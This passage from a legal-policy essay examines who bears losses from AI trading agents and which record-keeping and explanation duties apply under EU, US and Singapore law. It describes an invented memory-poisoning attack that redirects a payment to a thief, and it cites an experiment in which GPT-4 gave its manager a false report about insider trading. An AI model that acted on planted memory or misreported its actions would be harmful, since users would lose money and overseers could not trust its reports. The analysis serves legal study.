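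The majority added that the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades. Quoine had therefore broken its contract. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, whose price had risen sharply, so B2C2 was entitled to damages instead.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel. He asked what a human trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and found an answer in B2C2's email to Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade by algorithm without bargaining for a right to review the results, and that a court should not add one afterwards.

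Mance's test leads to the more sensible result when a price is 250 times the market rate. It would be harder to apply to tokens as volatile as those in DX Terminal Pro, because an honest trader might not recognise a mistaken price. Late cancellations can also hurt other people. B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, although nobody argued that this should prevent a reversal.

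The result at least left the loss with Quoine, the party best placed to avoid it. The trial judge listed seven precautions that Quoine had failed to take, including an alert, a price limit on forced trades and a check that the customer owned the assets being sold.

### Why a language model is harder to judge

Boonen could explain in court why he had chosen the number 10, but no person chooses the price when a language model generates an offer. The trial judge limited his reasoning to programs that "have no mind of their own" and left artificial intelligence for a later case. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, a legal article, discusses whose mental state should count when such a system makes a contract without human involvement at the time.

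Even if a developer removed the randomness from a model's output, they would still be unable to predict its answer to a prompt that nobody had tried. The developer knows nothing about the trade, the harness author wrote a template, the deployer chose the tools, and the user asked for a profit, so all four could truthfully deny knowing that the other side had made a mistake. The contract would then stand, and people who trade through agents could keep windfalls that a human trader would have to give back.

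The Court of Appeal considered a similar objection to automated trading in general and answered that a programmer need only have had the type of mistake in mind, not the particular one. That answer works if someone tells an agent to look for sellers who misplace decimal points, because the saved prompt would prove the intention, but not if the agent finds the opportunity by itself.

Suppose a seller's agent offers 1,000 tokens for $2 in total when it meant $2 each. The buyer's agent writes in its reasoning text that the seller has obviously made an error, and accepts before the offer disappears. A human buyer who thought the same could not enforce the sale. It is an open question whether a court would treat the agent's text as its deployer's knowledge, but there is a good case for doing so, since the deployer appointed the agent to judge offers in his place. The text would also be more useful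 here than in most disputes, because the law of mistake depends on what the buyer knew, not why the buyer acted. It could therefore be good evidence even if it misstated the agent's reasons for accepting.

Under the majority's rule, what the deployer learns before a trade also matters. A deployer who reads such a text and leaves the agent running to profit from the next error has the relevant knowledge. This gives deployers a reason not to read their logs, although the court treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge. Records of alerts and of who opened them would help to prove actual knowledge or deliberate ignorance.

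### Agency and fiduciary duty

In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, called the principal. An AI agent is not a person. Quoine argued at trial that the law should treat trading algorithms as legal agents, but the judge declined to decide the point.

A user may have to honour an AI agent's deals even without that label. The Court of Appeal relied on an English case from 2007 in which insurers had to honour policies that software issued on their behalf without asking them. A stranger who sells to an AI agent would probably need to prove that the user had put it forward to make deals of that kind. The wallet's permissions and the agent's earlier trades would be good evidence of this. A private instruction to spend no more than $500 would probably not help the user, because the seller would not have seen it.

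Agency law is more useful against a human deployer. A firm that trades for a customer can be a legal agent, which has to follow the customer's instructions. The customer would have to prove what those instructions were on the day of the trade, and would need a dated copy of the mandate to do so.

Some firms also owe a fiduciary duty, which means they must put the client's interests before their own. The claimant has to prove that the firm owed this duty and broke it, for example by selling the client's tokens cheaply to a friend. The evidence would include the firm's fees, its own trades and its links to the buyer. Finder reports that Coinbase has a separate product, Coinbase Advisor, which is registered as a fiduciary and asks the user to approve every action, so the strictest duty applies to the product that leaves the decision to a person.

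An exchange does not necessarily hold its customers' coins on trust. Quoine kept balances in a database that did not have to match the coins in its wallet. The Court of Appeal thought this was closer to a bank deposit than to a trust. If a similar exchange went bankrupt, its customers might therefore have to claim alongside its other creditors.

### Negligence and California's AB 316

A claimant in negligence has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the loss. California's general rule, as restated in a California Legislature (2025) analysis, makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the injured person was also careless. After an agent makes a bad payment, the claimant would want the log of checks, the deployer's earlier incident reports and published research on the same attack,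 which together could show that the danger was known and that a cheap precaution was missing.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm", so a deployer cannot use the agent's autonomy as a defence. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws, under *California AB 316* (2025). The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts gives 1 January 2026 as its starting date. The statute does not limit the type of harm, so it appears to cover financial losses.

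Under AB 316, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame somebody else, so liability is not automatic. A deployer could argue that a thief caused the loss, that nobody could have expected the attack, or that the user had ignored a warning. The act does not cancel a platform's terms. It also applies to users, so someone whose agent cheats a stranger cannot blame the software.

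Negligence is also a weak basis for these claims because courts in many countries hesitate to compensate purely financial losses unless the parties had a contract or another close relationship. A user has a relationship with the company that runs the agent, but often has none with the model's developer.

### Product liability in the European Union

Product liability looks more promising at first because the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this liability to software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and treats their developers as manufacturers. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the directive entered into force on 8 December 2024 and member states must implement it by 9 December 2026. It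 will apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

The directive will do little for most people whose agents lose money. Its preamble states that "pure economic loss", meaning a financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to property or data, should not by itself trigger liability. An agent that buys a worthless token causes this kind of loss. A user whose tokens were stolen might argue that the tokens are property, but they are undamaged and are now held at a different address.

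The directive best fits a case in which an agent deletes the only copy of a private key. The tokens are still on the ledger, but nobody can move them. The directive's preamble calls for compensation when a defective product causes material loss by destroying data, so a consumer could argue that the loss includes the value of the tokens. A log of the agent's file operations would be the main evidence. The claim would fail if the user had a free backup, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

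The directive also excludes free, open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. A hobbyist who downloads a free agent may therefore have no manufacturer to sue under the directive, while a paying customer of a company that hosts the same program can sue that company. Both can still bring claims under national contract or negligence law.

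### Recovering money from the recipient

The person who received the money is sometimes the best person to sue. To succeed in a claim for unjust enrichment, the Singapore court requires the claimant to prove that the recipient gained, that the gain came at the claimant's expense, and that it was unjust. A payment made by mistake can qualify, but a valid contract normally defeats the claim. Quoine argued that cancelling the trades prevented an unjust gain, but the court rejected this because the trades were valid contracts. The same rule would stop most users from reclaiming what their agents lost in ordinary trades.

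A mistaken gift involves no such contract. If Pash had sued the stranger who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens, the session transcript could have shown that the agent meant to give away about $300. But if it showed an instruction to stage the mistake, the claim would have failed. Even with a good claim, Pash might have recovered little, because the stranger got only about $40,000 for the tokens, and courts often reduce such claims when an innocent recipient has spent the money.

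Assets may be recoverable even after they pass to third parties. The Singapore court describes a 2018 Canadian case, *Copytrack v Wall*, in which a company sent an investor ether instead of its own, less valuable tokens, and the ether then went to third parties. The Canadian court let the company trace and recover about C$400,000 worth, without deciding exactly how property law applies to cryptocurrency. The ledger makes tracing easy, but the claimant still has to find out who controls the final address.

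### One theft, with and without a record

In this invented case, a company in California runs an agent for a customer. A thief sends the agent a chat message that plants in its memory a false note that lists the thief's wallet address as the customer's savings account. Three weeks later, the customer asks the agent to move $12,000 into savings, and the agent sends it to the thief.

With a complete decision record, the customer can show that the note came from a stranger, that the agent used it to fill in the address, and that the harness never checked new recipients. Patlan and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2025, so the company could have foreseen it. AB 316 prevents the company from blaming the agent's autonomy. But the record also shows that the customer dismissed a notice about the changed savings address. If a court set aside the thief's share and held the company 75%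 responsible and the customer 25%, the company would pay $9,000 and the customer would bear the other $3,000.

Without the record, there is only a valid payment to an unknown address. Suppose an expert gives these probabilities:

| Possible cause | Probability |
|---|---|
| A planted note misled the agent | 40% |
| The customer gave the agent the wrong address | 25% |
| A thief stole the key from the customer's computer | 20% |
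| The agent copied a lookalike address from the payment history | 15% |

A civil claimant usually has to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true. The planted note is the most likely cause, but its probability is only 40%, so the customer bears the whole $12,000 loss.

The customer can make a better argument by proving that the company should have had a check on new recipients and did not. That check would have stopped both the planted note and the lookalike address, which together account for 55%, so the customer can win without knowing which of them happened. Sending a few dollars to a new address would show whether the agent has such a check now, although the company might have changed its software since the theft.

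### Proposals for who should pay

Rodrigo Coelho, who runs the blockchain company Edge & Node, says in Mavrou's *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep* that whoever operates an agent is already responsible for the outcome by default. Some people would go further and make deployers strictly liable, so that users would not have to prove carelessness. This would encourage firms to build better checks. But a user could then choose a reckless strategy, keep any profits and make the deployer cover the losses. To prevent this, the rule would have to distinguish malfunctions from bad luck, which again requires good records. Strict liability would also not help people like Pash, who deploy their own agents.

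Daud Jawad, a security engineer whom Mavrou also interviewed, says that in practice the parties usually share responsibility according to how they deployed the system and what happened. Dividing losses by what each party controlled is fair in principle, because the developer of a faulty memory system and a user who was careless with a login should not pay for each other's errors. But working out each party's share could take several experts and the private logs of three companies, which makes no sense for a $300 loss.

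Compulsory insurance would pay victims even if the deployer had no money. But insurers rely on most customers not claiming at once, and agents can act alike, as they did in the rush into FEET. A flaw in one popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Low limits on each claim would make this manageable, but would leave the largest losses uninsured.

Legal personality would let victims sue the agent itself, much as they can sue a company. The agent could pay only from its own funds, and after a serious error its wallet may be empty. Its deployer could claim to be a separate legal person who owes nothing. Unless the law also required the agent to hold capital or insurance, victims would be worse off than they are now.

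A more modest rule would probably do more good than any of these. If a deployer cannot produce a record it should have kept, the court could presume the record would have supported the user. Deployers would no longer benefit from losing evidence, but they would not have to compensate users for every bad trade. Honest companies lose data too, so deployers should be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as a model provider's logs.

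### Losses that nobody pays for

The term "accountability gap" fits best when the law makes nobody but the victim responsible for a loss, though people often use it for any uncompensated loss. Suppose a careful user runs a free AI agent with sensible limits, and a previously unknown fault sends the funds to an address nobody controls. There is no thief, careless company or recipient who gained from the error, so the user bears the loss. Such cases should become rarer as researchers publish more faults, because deployers can foresee published faults.

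A loss that the user accepted in a platform's terms is not a gap in liability, even if the terms seem harsh. A theft by an unknown attacker is not a gap either, because the thief owes the money. But the victim has to find the thief, who, as Marino and Juels note, can avoid the exchanges that would identify him. New liability rules for AI would not make him easier to find, though they could give the victim somebody else to sue.

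Sometimes the responsible party is an organisation with no registered company behind it. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, token holders can govern software by voting. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, sued Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading platform. A federal court in California held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a group of people acting together without forming a company. In June 2023 the court ordered the DAO to pay a $643,542 penalty.

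A group that deploys an agent therefore cannot avoid a lawsuit just by not registering a company. But *CFTC v Ooki DAO* is a limited precedent for users, because the court entered final judgment by default after the DAO failed to appear, and the penalty was owed to the government. The court did not decide whether individual token holders must personally compensate a customer if the DAO's treasury is empty.

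## What the law requires firms to record and explain

A court can count a missing record against a deployer only if the deployer should have kept it. Financial regulators decide most of the records that licensed firms must keep. Their rules contain three duties that people often treat as one. The table applies each duty to the invented OTTER trade, in which an agent used an outdated price and paid $2,900 for tokens worth $2,000.

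| Duty | What it would produce for the OTTER trade | Who it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a record of the order | The customer, the time, 1,000 OTTER, $2.90 each | The regulator |
| Keep a log of the AI system | The $3.00 price it read, the model version, the checks it passed | The firm and the regulator |
| Explain the decision to the person affected | "The agent used one exchange's price, which was hours old" | The customer |

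A firm can meet one of these duties without meeting the others. For example, an exchange may have a complete record of an order but not know that a language model chose it. A firm may also explain a trade fluently without keeping any records the customer could use to check the explanation.

### EU rules for trading algorithms

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, covers financial instruments such as shares, bonds and derivatives. It therefore applies to a firm whose agent trades bitcoin futures or tokenised shares, but not to one whose agent only swaps ether for memecoins.

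Within that field, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's securities regulator, counts trading as algorithmic if a program determines at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a person approves every order. The rules therefore cover a co-pilot that drafts orders for approval, but not a program that only points out an opportunity.

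Article 17 of MiFID II, in *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, requires firms to test and monitor their trading systems and to tell the regulator that they use them. The regulator can also demand a description of the firm's strategies. A related EU regulation on market data requires investment firms to keep details of their orders and transactions for five years.

More detailed rules, known as RTS 6, deal with the software. The British version, in the handbook of the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, requires firms to record when each material change was made, who made it, who approved it and what it was. Article 12 of RTS 6 also requires a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all of the firm's unexecuted orders at once. This is useful on an exchange where orders wait for a buyer or seller, but much less so for a swap on a blockchain, which usually settles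 in a single transaction and leaves no open order to cancel.

The duty to record changes would be demanding for firms that use language-model agents. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, and its examples include retraining a machine-learning component and replacing a data feed. ESMA does not mention prompts, but its definition seems to cover changes to them. DX Research Group found before DX Terminal Pro opened that even a small change in wording can alter how an agent trades. A licensed firm would have to document each edit to a live agent's prompt and test the agent again. ESMA also warns that small changes can add up to a material one that nobody has tested.

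If another company supplies the model, the firm may not know when it changes. ESMA says the firm remains fully responsible. The firm's contracts should give it access to test documents and records, and it must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. A small fund that rents a model from a leading laboratory may struggle to negotiate such terms, though it can always stop sending the model's orders.

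RTS 6 requires firms to apply limits on price, order value and volume before an order reaches the market. ESMA says traders should not be able to override these limits or avoid them by splitting an order.

ESMA comes closest to a duty to explain when it discusses compliance staff, who must have a general understanding of how their firm's algorithms work. From this rule, ESMA concludes that the algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This goes further than the rule, because a person can understand how an agent generally works without knowing why it made a particular trade. The guidance addresses firms and their supervisors, so it doesn't entitle customers to an explanation.

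### What crypto firms must record under MiCA

The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) covers ordinary tokens and the firms that exchange, hold or manage them for clients. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts more MiCA delegated acts* (2025) summarises Article 68(9), which requires these firms to record all their services, activities, orders and transactions. They must keep the records for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks, and give them to clients on request. Access to these records could matter more to a client who has lost money than any of the rules on explanations.

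The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1140* (2025) sets out how firms must keep the required records. Regulators must be able to reconstruct "each key stage" in the processing of an order and see what a record contained before any correction. The records must also be impossible to "manipulate or alter". The regulation lets firms choose the technology, so a hash chain is optional.

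When a client has given a firm discretion to trade, Article 8 requires the transaction record to identify the person or algorithm within the firm that decided to buy or sell. If both took part, the firm must name the one with primary responsibility. Suppose a portfolio manager's agent proposes a trade and an employee approves it after two seconds. The firm could name either of them, and if the trade goes badly, it may prefer to name whichever is easier to defend. A log of how long employees spend on approvals would help a regulator challenge that choice.

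Article 8 requires firms to identify the algorithm, but not to record its prompt or its reasons. A strict regulator might argue that the model's answer is a "key stage" in processing the order, so the firm must be able to reconstruct it. The more natural reading is that processing begins once there is an order, although the regulation also requires details of every "initial decision to deal". Until a regulator or court settles this, a firm could comply with the more natural reading without knowing why its agent bought a token.

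Firms must also keep electronic communications relating to client orders, even if no transaction follows. Chat messages in which a customer instructs an exchange's own agent seem to qualify. If so, the exchange would have a dated copy of the mandate, including any instructions the agent ignored, which would not appear on the ledger.

These duties fall on the firm, not its customers. If a customer connects an outside agent to an exchange, the decision is made outside the exchange, so Article 8 doesn't require the exchange to identify the agent. The order can look exactly like one the customer typed.

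### Why the AI Act mostly misses trading agents

The EU's AI Act has more direct rules on logs and explanations, but the main ones apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk:

- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life.
- Article 19 makes the provider, usually the developer, keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, who must also monitor the system and assign people to oversee it.
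- Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documents that financial law already requires.

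The act lists high-risk uses of AI, which in finance include assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. The potential to lose a lot of money does not by itself make a trading agent high-risk. ESMA confirms that AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside the category, although the EU reviews the list every year. If a platform also used its trading model to decide whether a customer could repay a loan, the high-risk duties would apply to that task but not to the trades. If an agent talks to customers, a separate rule requires the company to make clear that they are dealing with AI.

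Even for systems on the list, the duties have not started. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A company that advertises its trading agent's log as a legal requirement of the AI Act is therefore wrong, because trading agents are not on the list and the duties are not yet in effect.

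EU data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. If a firm's agent emptied a customer's account, the customer could try to use this right. But it may not apply to trades, because lawmakers had in mind decisions about people, such as refusing someone credit, and a decision to buy the token OTTER is mainly about the token.

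### Order records and guidance in the United States

In the United States, Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a broker to record the terms of each customer order, the account and the times it received and entered the order. If the customer placed the order electronically, the broker only has to note that fact. Rule 17a-4 requires the broker to keep this record for at least three years, either in a form that nobody can erase or in a system that tracks every change.

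Investment advisers have a similar duty under Rule 204-2, which requires them to name the person who recommended a trade and the person who placed it. The SEC evidently did not expect one program to do both. An adviser could name the employee responsible for the agent, which would give a regulator someone to question but little insight into the trade.

The SEC's market access rule, 15c3-5, applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange or let customers do so. These brokers must have controls that reject orders above set credit limits and orders whose price or size suggests an error. The broker must keep authority over these controls. A broker that disclaims responsibility for a customer's agent therefore still has to check the agent's orders.

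All of these rules concern securities. Many tokens are not securities, so trades in them can fall outside the rules even when an American company handles them. Exchanges that transmit customers' money must also keep records under federal anti-money-laundering rules, but those records concern who sent funds to whom.

The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokers, comes much closer to describing a decision record. It suggests that firms monitor their AI systems, which "may include" storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. It also warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace, and asks firms to consider how they will track an agent's actions and decisions. These are suggestions, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision and records bind its members whatever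 technology they use. Ruppert's January 2026 post for FINRA, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, included trade-execution agents among the types that firms were beginning to explore, and stated that it created no new requirements.

Retail agents make this harder because the broker often doesn't run them. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* describes how customers connect Claude or another assistant to a separate Robinhood account. The assistant reads balances and past orders and sends trade orders back. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* reports that the AI company's terms apply once the customer's data reaches it. The broker has the order, but the prompt and any reasoning text may exist only in the systems of an AI company that no financial regulator supervises.

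Foster and Sherman (2026) asked the SEC about this split in a letter of 23 June. Five other House members signed the letter, which Finder wrongly attributes to the House Financial Services Committee. The letter's 13 questions include whether the SEC requires transaction logs for agent trading, whether a customer's choice of an outside agent changes the broker's duty to keep records, and whether the agent's provider must keep its own records. The last question matters most for explaining a loss, because the provider is most likely to have the evidence. The members wanted answers by 31 July, but Finder had found no public reply when it wrote in August.

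SEC chairman Paul Atkins seems unlikely to write detailed rules on AI soon. FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets* reports that he rejected an entirely new regime but told firms to expect scrutiny of how they govern their models and how explainable those models are. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he praises how the SEC handled electronic trading in the 1990s, when it let the systems develop before writing a framework for them. This approach gives firms room to experiment, but customers who lose money in the meantime have to rely on older rules.

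The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives and can pursue fraud in ordinary crypto trading, but it has no general power to set record-keeping rules for exchanges that only sell tokens. WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that the chairman, Michael Selig, has indicated that the agency may write rules for AI in trading and financial advice. According to Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026), he promised in August to propose crypto market rules under the agency's existing powers if Congress did not advance the CLARITY Act, which would create a federal framework for digital assets. Neither plan has yet created a duty that a customer could enforce.

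### Singapore's principles on explanations

In 2018, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). Under these principles, people should receive, on request, a clear explanation of what data an AI-driven decision about them used and how the data affected it. They should also be able to ask for a review. The principles are not binding. Like the EU's Article 86, they deal with decisions about a person, so they fit a refused loan better than a bad trade.

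In November 2025 MAS proposed broader guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, including those that use agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and apply controls on testing, human oversight, explainability and system changes, with stricter controls for riskier uses. Like the European trading rules, the proposal treats explainability mainly as something a firm needs to control its own system.

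### Three agents, and the duties that reach them

In the table, the fund manager manages clients' crypto under a MiCA licence in the EU, or as a registered adviser in the United States. A manager licensed under the EU's separate fund laws must also record its transactions. The retail customer connects an outside agent to an exchange account, and the hobbyist trades only his own money from his own wallet.

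| Duty | Licensed fund manager's agent | Retail customer's agent on an exchange | Hobbyist's agent with its own wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU order records (MiCA) | Manager records the trade and identifies the algorithm | Exchange records the order but need not identify the agent | None |
| EU algorithm controls (MiFID II) | Only for an investment firm trading financial instruments | None on the customer | None |
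| AI Act logs and explanations | None for trading | None for trading | None |
| US order records | Adviser and broker, for securities | Broker, for securities | None |
| US market-access checks | Broker with market access, for securities | Broker with market access, for securities | None |
| Singapore's FEAT principles | Non-binding, for decisions about clients | Non-binding, for the exchange's own decisions about customers | None |
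| Express duty to give a reason for each trade | None | None | None |

If the exchange runs the agent and the customer gives it discretion over the account, the customer's position is closer to that of the fund manager's clients, and the record must identify the algorithm. Two customers with the same model and the same losses may therefore be entitled to different records if one of them connected the model himself.

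The hobbyist's column is empty because these laws protect clients, and he has none. The AI Act also excludes purely personal use from its definition of a deployer. Pash had no duty under any of these rules to keep Lobstar Wilde's transcript, even though the transfer affected everyone who held the token. Laws against fraud and market manipulation can still apply to a hobbyist, and an American court can penalise him if he destroys evidence after he starts to expect a lawsuit. By then, the harness may already have overwritten the prompt.

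The company that supplies the hobbyist's software may also escape these requirements. In April 2026 SEC staff said when they would not object to an unregistered interface for crypto trading. Mondaq's *SEC staff issues statement on broker dealer registration for crypto user interfaces* explains that tools that help users prepare transactions from their own wallets are more likely to qualify, but that ranking or describing the options can create a risk. An agent that chooses and signs trades does much more than help users prepare them, so its supplier shouldn't assume the statement offers protection.

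### Should firms have to explain each trade?

The best argument for requiring explanations is that customers need them to seek redress. A person who knows only that an account has lost $5,000 can't tell whether the agent exceeded a limit or the loss was bad luck, and few people will pay a lawyer to find out. If a thousand customers complain about one agent, explanations could also show supervisors whether a faulty price feed or a falling market caused the losses.

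Explanations might also help to detect manipulation, because the rules against it often depend on intent. In US derivatives markets, for example, spoofing means placing an order while intending to cancel it before it is executed, but an honest trader who has a change of mind leaves much the same record of orders and cancellations.

A duty to explain may produce a misleading record. In the insider-trading experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, it would have produced GPT-4's false report to its manager. A duty to preserve the model's output would also have kept its private discussion of the tip. Models often leave out what influenced them even without any intent to deceive, so a regulator that accepted their explanations could become more confident without being better informed.

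Opponents also point out that human traders need not justify every trade, which is true of people who trade for themselves but less so of professionals. A firm that advises a client on crypto in the EU must already provide a suitability report showing how the advice fits the client's objectives. The firm can write this report from its own files because it covers the client's needs, not the cause of the adviser's opinion. A human trader can also answer questions in court, as Boonen did, whereas an agent can only produce new text about the trade. So there is a fair case for asking more of firms that use agents, but not for asking them to state the cause of a trade when they cannot know it.

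Cost is a stronger objection. Suppose DX Terminal Pro's users had asked about 1% of its 300,000 onchain actions, and each careful answer had taken an employee half an hour (the 1% and the half hour are invented). The 3,000 answers would have taken 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work, for an event that lasted three weeks. A large exchange could spread such costs over millions of customers, but a small firm might stop offering agents. Firms would probably cut costs by having another language model write the answers, which would bring back the problem of unfaithful explanations.

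Preserving the records is much cheaper. If each of the event's 7.5 million prompts and answers took 20 kilobytes (also an invented figure), the archive would be about 150 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Keeping it secure for five years would cost more than the drive, but nobody would have to write anything until a customer disputed a trade.

A duty to preserve prompts could expose firms' trading secrets. Firms raised the same objection to a 2015 CFTC proposal that automated traders keep their source code available to the agency without a subpoena, and the agency withdrew the plan in 2020. Prompts may also contain personal details, which firms may keep under MiCA's record rules only as far as supervision requires. Even a firm that has kept the exact prompt may be unable to rerun it, because developers often withdraw old models well before five years have passed.

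If reasoning text can be used against a firm, the firm might avoid having any to preserve by choosing a model that doesn't produce it or a supplier that keeps it hidden. A good rule would therefore require firms to record the instruction, the data the model read, the proposed action and the checks, whether or not there was any reasoning text, and to say so if the text was missing.

On balance, the duty to preserve records is the better one to make compulsory. After a dispute, firms could then owe customers an explanation limited to facts the record can confirm, such as which instruction was in force, which prices the agent used and whether the trade was within its limits. The OTTER user would learn what went wrong without the firm having to guess why the model chose the token.

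This rule would still not cover hobbyists, and it probably shouldn't. Nobody could inspect every home computer that runs an agent, and the person who would have to follow the rule is usually the one who loses the money. The software's default settings are likely to matter more to hobbyists than the law. Pash says Lobstar Wilde could read transcripts of its old conversations, so OpenClaw had kept at least some of the agent's history without a regulator requiring it.
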